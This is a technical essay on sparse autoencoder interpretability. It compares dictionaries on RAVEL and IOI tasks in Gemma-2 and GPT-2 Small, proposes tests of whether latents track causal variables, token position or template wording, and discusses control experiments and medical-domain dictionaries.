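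In Gemma-2-2B, standard L1 autoencoders did worst on this test and Matryoshka autoencoders did best. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains several dictionaries of increasing size, each contained in the next, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation with only a few latents. The smallest is like the narrow dictionary in the nine-city example, which has too few latents to represent every city separately and has to use shared values. The larger dictionaries can then add latents for countries and cities. Karvonen and colleagues also say the nested design keeps general features from splitting into many specific ones, though they don't show that this is why the RAVEL scores are higher.

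Scores on the RAVEL test were also highest when more than 400 latents were active, above the 20 to 200 that researchers usually aim for. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse dictionary has to combine several concepts in each active latent, and the dictionary with one latent per city is the extreme case of this. TopK dictionaries with only three active latents gave the best edits for IOI, but the names and their order vary independently in IOI prompts. A setting that works for IOI may therefore be a poor choice for prompts about cities.

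RAVEL scores also depend on whether the reconstruction error is added back after the edit. Many editing experiments add it back so that only the chosen latents change. Karvonen and colleagues left it out because including it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. The error probably still contains information about the original city, which works against the edit.

### Training text or choice of latents

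The general-text autoencoders in MIB scored higher than the Wikipedia autoencoder of Huang and colleagues but gained less over their baseline. On continent, country and language, the MIB autoencoders averaged about 62% in both models, while the Wikipedia autoencoder averaged about 51% with held-out cities. The baseline is to replace the whole activation, which does not separate the attributes at all. This gave about 58% in MIB and 40.5% in the test by Huang and colleagues (averaged over all entity types). Over these baselines, the MIB autoencoders gained about four or five points and the Wikipedia autoencoder about eight.

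The studies also chose latents differently. Huang and colleagues used a classifier that wasn't trained on the effects of edits, while MIB used a mask trained on those effects. Their results for neurons and DAS show that training on effects can give good scores, but nobody in these studies applied both selection methods to the same autoencoder, so it isn't known how much the Wikipedia autoencoder would have gained from a mask. The studies used different language models, layers and widths too.

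The comparisons with neurons in MIB and GPT-2 Small are more informative because only the units change, not the selection method. In these comparisons, general-text dictionaries rarely separate city attributes better than the model's own coordinates do. Every autoencoder was trained on general text, so the comparisons can't show whether narrower text would help. In SAEBench, variants differed even when trained on identical text, so a fair comparison of training texts would have to use the same variant and the same number of active latents.

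### Invented people and templated biographies

*AlignSAE* (2025) has the closest thing to a narrow entity dataset, built from 1,000 invented people. Each has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and templates turn these facts into five biographies per person. Because the people are invented, the language model first has to be trained on the biographies. Concept labels also guide the autoencoder's training, so it is partly a supervised dictionary.

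Invented people could solve one problem with cities, which is that two cities can't share a country without sharing a continent. If the generator fills in people's attributes independently, two people can share a university and nothing else. Nelson and colleagues require such pairs in their conditions for a unique dictionary. But each person's name still fixes all six attributes at once, and 1,000 latents are enough to give everyone their own. Separate latents for each attribute would therefore be possible, but they wouldn't necessarily give the lowest loss.

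*AlignSAE* also compares its autoencoder with a standard one. If both were trained on the same activations, this comparison can show what the concept labels add. Measuring the effect of the narrow text would require training one of the dictionaries on general text, and no such comparison seems to have been published for *AlignSAE* or any other dictionary trained on templated biographies. A dictionary trained on web text would be at a disadvantage with invented people, because its training text never mentions them, but it could still have latents for real universities and cities.

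*AlignSAE* uses two question templates for training and two others for testing, to check whether the latents still work when the wording changes. A dictionary with one latent per person could do well on tests that only measure which latents predict an answer, for the same reason that Huang and colleagues' classifiers could read every laureate's birth year on new templates. Testing on people left out of training would be harder, because such a dictionary has no latent for them.

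## Testing whether a latent holds outside its template

A latent may respond only to a particular name or only to the template's wording, so testing it requires changing both. Even then, if the names stay at the same token positions, as they do in the templates that Makelov and colleagues used, the test can't show whether the latent follows name order or token position. Telling such properties apart requires prompts where they would produce different activations.

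### Five tests

Suppose a task dictionary for an S-inhibition head has four latents, each active under one condition:

- The causal-variable latent is active when the repeated name was the second of the two names (the order ABB).
- The token latent is active when John is anywhere in the prompt, in either role.
- The position latent is active when the repeated word first occurred at token 4.
- The template latent is active when the prompt contains "had lots of fun at the".

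Each test in the table departs further from the training prompts than the one before it. The predictions are inferred from the four definitions, not taken from experimental results or a published protocol.

| Change to the prompts | Causal-variable latent | Token latent | Position latent | Template latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Active for ABB | Inactive | Active for ABB | Active on its own wording |
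| New template, first two names still at tokens 2 and 4 | Active for ABB | Active if John occurs | Active for ABB | Inactive |
| Two extra tokens at the start | Active for ABB | Active if John occurs | Active for BAB | Active on its own wording |
| Three different names | Inactive | Active if John occurs | Inactive | Active on its own wording |
| Web text | Active where the second of two names recurs | Active where John has occurred | Active only if the word at token 4 recurs | Almost never active |

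Only the third and fifth tests separate the causal variable from token position. A shift of two tokens gives a clearer result than a shift of one. With two extra tokens, as in "Well, then, Mary and John had", the names are at tokens 4 and 6. The repeated name now first occurs at token 4 in BAB prompts, so the position latent activates on the opposite name order. With a shift of one token, there is no name at token 4 and the position latent does not activate. That result would be harder to interpret, because the latent might also be inactive if the unfamiliar opening disturbed the head.

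In a fixed template, the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name also reveals the order of the names. Shifting the whole sentence doesn't change this distance, so to test whether a latent measures it, the experimenter has to insert or remove words between the occurrences.

A latent can also fail a test because the model does not use the variable at that head on the new prompts. The experimenter should therefore first patch the head's whole activation on those prompts. If replacing the activation from an ABB prompt with one from a BAB prompt no longer changes the answer, the test gives no evidence about the latent.

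### Separating the meanings of "indirect object"

Latents for a particular indirect object need a more specific version of the fourth test. In a standard prompt, Mary is the person who receives something, the only name that occurs once, and the word the model is about to output. Three changes pull these apart:

1. "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a book to" has three unrepeated names. A latent for "Mary occurs once" should stay active at full strength, while a latent for the model's output should weaken if the model now divides its probability between Mary and John.
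2. "When Mary and John went to the store, John got a book from" makes Mary the giver. She is still the unrepeated name and the natural next word, so only a latent for the recipient should turn off.
3. An extra sentence about Mary means that both names occur twice, which sometimes makes GPT-2 Small rank John above Mary. On those passages, a latent for the output should follow John, even though Mary is still the one who receives the book.

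The second change also replaces the final token, so the head's activation will shift for reasons unrelated to Mary. A fair comparison would use many names in the "from" sentence and check whether the latent still distinguishes Mary from the others.

These tests only measure when a latent is active. To also test its causal role, the experimenter could choose the latents for Mary and Mike on the training templates, then swap those same latents on the new prompts. This is stricter than the main editing test for IOI, which may use different latents for every prompt.

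### What the IOI experiments held out

Makelov and colleagues carried out part of the second test. Their held-out template begins "Then, [ ] and [ ] were working at the [place]" and continues with the subject deciding to give an object to someone. The first two names are still at tokens 2 and 4, so this template can't show whether a latent depends on name order or on absolute position.

The third template does change the distance between the repeated name's two occurrences. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, they are 11 or 13 tokens apart in both training templates, depending on the order of the names, and 7 or 9 tokens apart in the third. A latent that had learned to look 11 tokens back would fail there. In other respects the third template is a mild test, because it has the same opening and, like one of the training templates, describes two people at a place and then a gift.

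It is less clear whether the tests used new names. Makelov and colleagues say they split the names evenly between training and testing, but the sweep on L10H0 seems to have used all 216, and two other details suggest that at least one other experiment also used names from training.

The first is the supervised dictionary, which has vectors only for the names in its labelled prompts. The editing tests that compare autoencoders with supervised edits must therefore have used those names. Testing the autoencoder on names it hadn't seen would have required a supervised dictionary computed from names other than those the autoencoder was trained on, and Makelov and colleagues don't describe one.

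The second detail is that "template" is one of the possible labels for a latent in the figures for task dictionaries. This label makes little sense if all the evaluation prompts come from one held-out template, because a latent that is always active would match it perfectly. So the scoring prompts probably included several templates. A latent that responds only to the wording would also count as interpretable in those figures, although it has nothing to do with finding the indirect object.

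The even split may well apply to the recovered logit difference, which can be computed without labels or vectors for particular names. A good score on new names would then be informative. Suppose a dictionary had one latent for each of 108 training names, with directions as unrelated as random ones in 64 dimensions. The latent closest to a new name's vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it and could reconstruct only about a tenth of the vector's squared length. Real names have more in common than random directions do, such as gender or spelling, so latents shared by several names could do better.

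For the third test, Makelov and colleagues say only that their results also hold with shifted templates. They give no figures and don't explain whether they retrained the dictionaries on those templates. If they did, the result shows that the method works when names occur at various positions, but not that latents learned at tokens 2 and 4 track the names at other positions.

They report no test of single latents on prompts with three different names, and they list their use of templated tasks as a major limitation.

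### Two latents on web text

The fifth test has two examples, both latents from the output of the name mover L9H9. One is for 23 names that Makelov and colleagues associate with the letter "E", and the other is for the name Ashley. The researchers looked for OpenWebText passages that strongly activated the latents, then traced each activation back to earlier words and forward to the model's output.

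The backward step works because an attention head's output is a weighted sum. Let $A_t$ be the attention that the head pays to token $t$, $v_t$ the value it reads there, and $w$ the latent's encoder weights. Apart from the biases, the latent's input is

$$w \cdot \sum_t A_t v_t = \sum_t A_t\,(w \cdot v_t)$$

so each earlier token has its own share. For the forward step, they multiplied the latent's direction by the head's output matrix and the model's final matrix, which gives the latent's direct effect on every logit.

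On web text, the "E" latent activated just before words starting with "E". The largest contributions came from earlier "E" words, and the latent raised the logits of words starting with "E". This fits the role of a name mover, which copies an earlier word into the output. Makelov and colleagues rightly call this evidence anecdotal. Passages with strong activations show what the latent responds to most, but not how often it fails to activate before a suitable word or activates weakly on something else.

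The label with 23 names is too long for a task dictionary, and Makelov and colleagues show the Ashley latent as part of the same dictionary, so both latents almost certainly come from a dictionary trained on web text. The examples show that some latents learned from web text respond to names in IOI prompts and behave sensibly on web text. The paper doesn't test the harder question of whether a latent learned from IOI prompts works on web text.

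Running this test would take some care because the decoder bias contains whatever is constant in the training prompts. Suppose a latent for Mary is active when the component of $a - b_{\text{dec}}$ along its direction exceeds 1. On IOI prompts, this component is 2 when Mary is the indirect object and 0 otherwise. On web text, the head's average output at the word "to" will differ from the IOI average. If the difference has a component of 1.5 along the same direction, the latent will be active at almost every "to", whether or not the text mentions Mary, even if the direction still represents her well.

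One remedy is to subtract the average web-text activation at "to" instead of $b_{\text{dec}}$. The experimenter should report results with and without this change, because the re-centred dictionary differs slightly from the trained one.

F1 scores would also be misleading, because the condition is much rarer on web text. Suppose a latent is active every time Mary is the indirect object and on 0.1% of other activations. On IOI prompts with 216 equally common names, its precision is about 0.82. If the condition holds only once in 10,000 activations on web text, precision falls to about 0.09 even though the latent behaves as before. It is better to compare recall and the rate of false activations separately.

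### Inserting a few words into unrelated text

A more direct test for token latents is to put the suspected words into text where the supposed variable is absent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for latents that appear to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing activations on worked solutions and on other text. But worked solutions also contain words such as "wait" and "therefore" more often, so the comparison would also select a latent that responds only to one of those words.

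Ma and colleagues took the highest activation of each latent in every text and measured the difference between reasoning and other text with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 latents with the largest values. For each one, they found the words and short phrases in the reasoning texts that activated it most strongly, and inserted a few of them into the other texts. They tried several ways of doing this, for example putting three words at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding one three-word phrase. They then computed

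$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over texts and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the pooled standard deviation. A latent counted as token-driven if $d$ was at least 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Values between 0.5 and 0.8 made it partially token-driven.

Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few associated words activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents across 22 combinations of models, layers and reasoning datasets. They then asked a language model to find counterexamples for the remaining latents. The model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated these latents, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but no longer activated them. No latent met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent.

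The injection test is fairly harsh in one respect, because it classifies each latent by the strongest effect among all the ways of inserting words. Cohen's d also doesn't compare the latent's activation on injected text with its activation on real reasoning. If injecting words raises the average activation from 0.2 to 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1, then $d$ is 0.8 and the latent counts as token-driven, even if its average on reasoning text is 10. The paraphrases complement this test by checking whether the latent stays active when the wording changes but the reasoning stays the same.

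Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such latents. In their model, a reasoning activation is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait", and $g$ stands for everything that varies between different ways of expressing the reasoning. The vector $g$ is random, with an expected squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, which are at right angles to each other. The L1 penalty again takes $\lambda/2$ off each component, which removes the smallest ones altogether.

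Suppose $a = b = 3$, $\lambda = 2$ and $k - 1 = 100$. The cue has a component of 3, which shrinks to 2. The rest of the activation has the same expected squared length, but it is spread over 100 components that are typically about 0.3 each, so nearly all of them shrink to zero. A theorem by Ma and colleagues implies that the code keeps less than 0.1% of the expected squared length of this part. The sparse code therefore records the cue but loses almost all of the reasoning, even though the dictionary has every direction needed to represent it.

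This argument applies less to IOI. Name order has only two values and seems to have a shared direction in GPT-2 Small, so it is as simple as a cue. The preference for low-dimensional structure should help a dictionary represent name order, but it doesn't guarantee a single clean latent, since dictionaries tend to split order into many latents.

Token injection would also need adjustment for IOI. A latent for IO = Mary in a name mover's output should respond to the word "Mary", because the head's function is to copy that word. If the latent became active when "Mary" was inserted into a news article, this would not indicate a fault as long as the head was copying the name there too.

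A latent for S = John is easier to test. It should stay inactive when unrelated text mentions John once, but could activate when the text mentions him twice. If one mention is enough to activate it, it is a token latent. The experimenter could look for template latents by inserting "had lots of fun at the" into sentences about something else.

### Random directions and untrained models

A meaningless dictionary could pass some of the easier tests. One control is to run the same tests on a dictionary with random directions. Makelov and colleagues did this for editing, where a decoder frozen at its initial values worked much worse than a trained one. The same comparison could cover all five tests in the table. The encoder of a frozen-decoder dictionary still learns from the prompts, so some of its latents may reliably detect names or their order. If its latents pass such a test about as often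 as those of an ordinary dictionary, passing is weak evidence about the learned directions.

Another control trains the autoencoder in the same way, but on a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights. This copy can't do the task, so any latent that also appears in its autoencoder reflects the prompts and the architecture rather than something GPT-2 Small learned.

A rough calculation shows which latents to expect. With small random weights, a head in the first layer pays nearly equal attention to all earlier tokens. If the prompt has $T$ tokens up to and including the final "to", the head's output there is roughly

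$$z \approx \frac{1}{T}\big(r_{\text{Mary}} + 2\,r_{\text{John}} + \text{the other words}\big)$$

where $r_x$ is the random vector that the head produces for name $x$. John counts twice because his name occurs twice. A latent that points along $r_{\text{John}}$, with a threshold between one and two copies, will therefore be active when John is the subject and inactive when he is the indirect object. In this idealised case, the F1 score for S = John is close to 1. An untrained model could thus produce what looks like a latent for the repeated name.

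The order of the names, however, is mostly lost, because the sum is the same whether Mary or John comes first. Attention is never perfectly equal, so small differences between tokens 2 and 4 would preserve some information about order. But the output would then be a sum of separate vectors for the first, second and third names, which can't contain one order direction shared by all pairs of names. Deeper layers combine tokens in more complicated ways, so this calculation is only a guide to the early layers.

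Latents for individual names may be weak evidence about what GPT-2 Small learned, especially in the duplicate-token heads of the first layer. Latents that follow order on shifted prompts would be much stronger evidence. Makelov and colleagues report no dictionary for an untrained model, so it's unknown how many of the name latents in their task dictionaries would also appear in one.

### Evidence from medical text

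Nobody has tested task latents on web text, so any support from dictionaries trained on text that is narrower than the web but more varied than a template is indirect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text alone. They argue that this should help because a medical dictionary can represent medical concepts with latents that a general dictionary would use for frequent, generic patterns. The case for task dictionaries is similar.

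The corpus has about 195,000 examples, totaling 50 million tokens, and 183,000 of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. O'Neill and colleagues put every example into a uniform format, partly so that the dictionary would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. A fixed template also reduces the number of latents needed when its constant content goes into the decoder bias. But the IOI dictionaries are trained on one token position in a fixed sentence, while the medical ones are trained on whole texts. A heading that occurs in every medical question may still need a latent because it differs from the words around it.

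They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared them with the GemmaScope autoencoders. Both kinds are JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent is active only if its input exceeds a learned threshold. The autoencoders had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and up to about a million for Gemma-2-9B.

The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance in the activations at every level of sparsity. They also preserved more of the language model's performance. Automated and human evaluations found latents for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

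This comparison controls for more than the IOI comparison of task and web-text dictionaries, because width, variant and L0 are similar on both sides. However, training used 49 million tokens, which left at most about a million for a separate test. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee control, as the results with the TinyStories autoencoders showed.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined what the dictionaries missed by fitting a linear function that predicts the reconstruction error from the original activation. If the function predicts the error well, the dictionary has failed to learn some linear structure in the activation. The function predicted less of the error for medical dictionaries than for general ones. They conclude that a reasonably sized dictionary can learn all the features a domain requires, but a smaller error can't establish that, because the remaining error might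 still matter for some tasks.

An experimenter could apply the same idea to IOI by training a linear classifier to predict the indirect object from the reconstruction error of a web-text dictionary. High accuracy would confirm that the error still contains Mary's name, as the failed edits suggest.

### Why this says little about three sentence forms

The medical result supports narrowing the training data from general text to a broad subject. It provides much less evidence about narrowing the data further, to two or three sentences with slots.

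Freeing up latents helps only up to a point. Medicine contains far more concepts than a dictionary with 16,000 latents can cover separately, so it makes sense that removing non-medical data helps. A task dictionary with 1,024 latents already has more than enough for every name and both orders, so narrowing its data further would only free latents it doesn't need.

Varied training prompts also help a dictionary separate properties that a template ties together. An exam question about mononucleosis may or may not mention fever, and questions about other diseases mention fever too. The illness can appear near the beginning of the question or in the list of answers. Latents for fever, for mononucleosis and for a word's position in the question would therefore match different sets of activations. In the IOI training templates, each name order always comes with the same token positions and distances,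 no matter how many prompts the templates generate.

Training four dictionaries on increasingly broad data could show where narrowing the data stops helping. The first would be trained on two templates, the second on the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues, the third on web sentences in which one of two names recurs, and the last on all kinds of web text. The experimenter could keep the variant, width and number of training activations the same and run the five tests on each dictionary. If latents for name order failed to follow the names on shifted prompts in the first dictionary but followed them in the other three, the likely cause of the failure would be the fixed positions in the two-template data.
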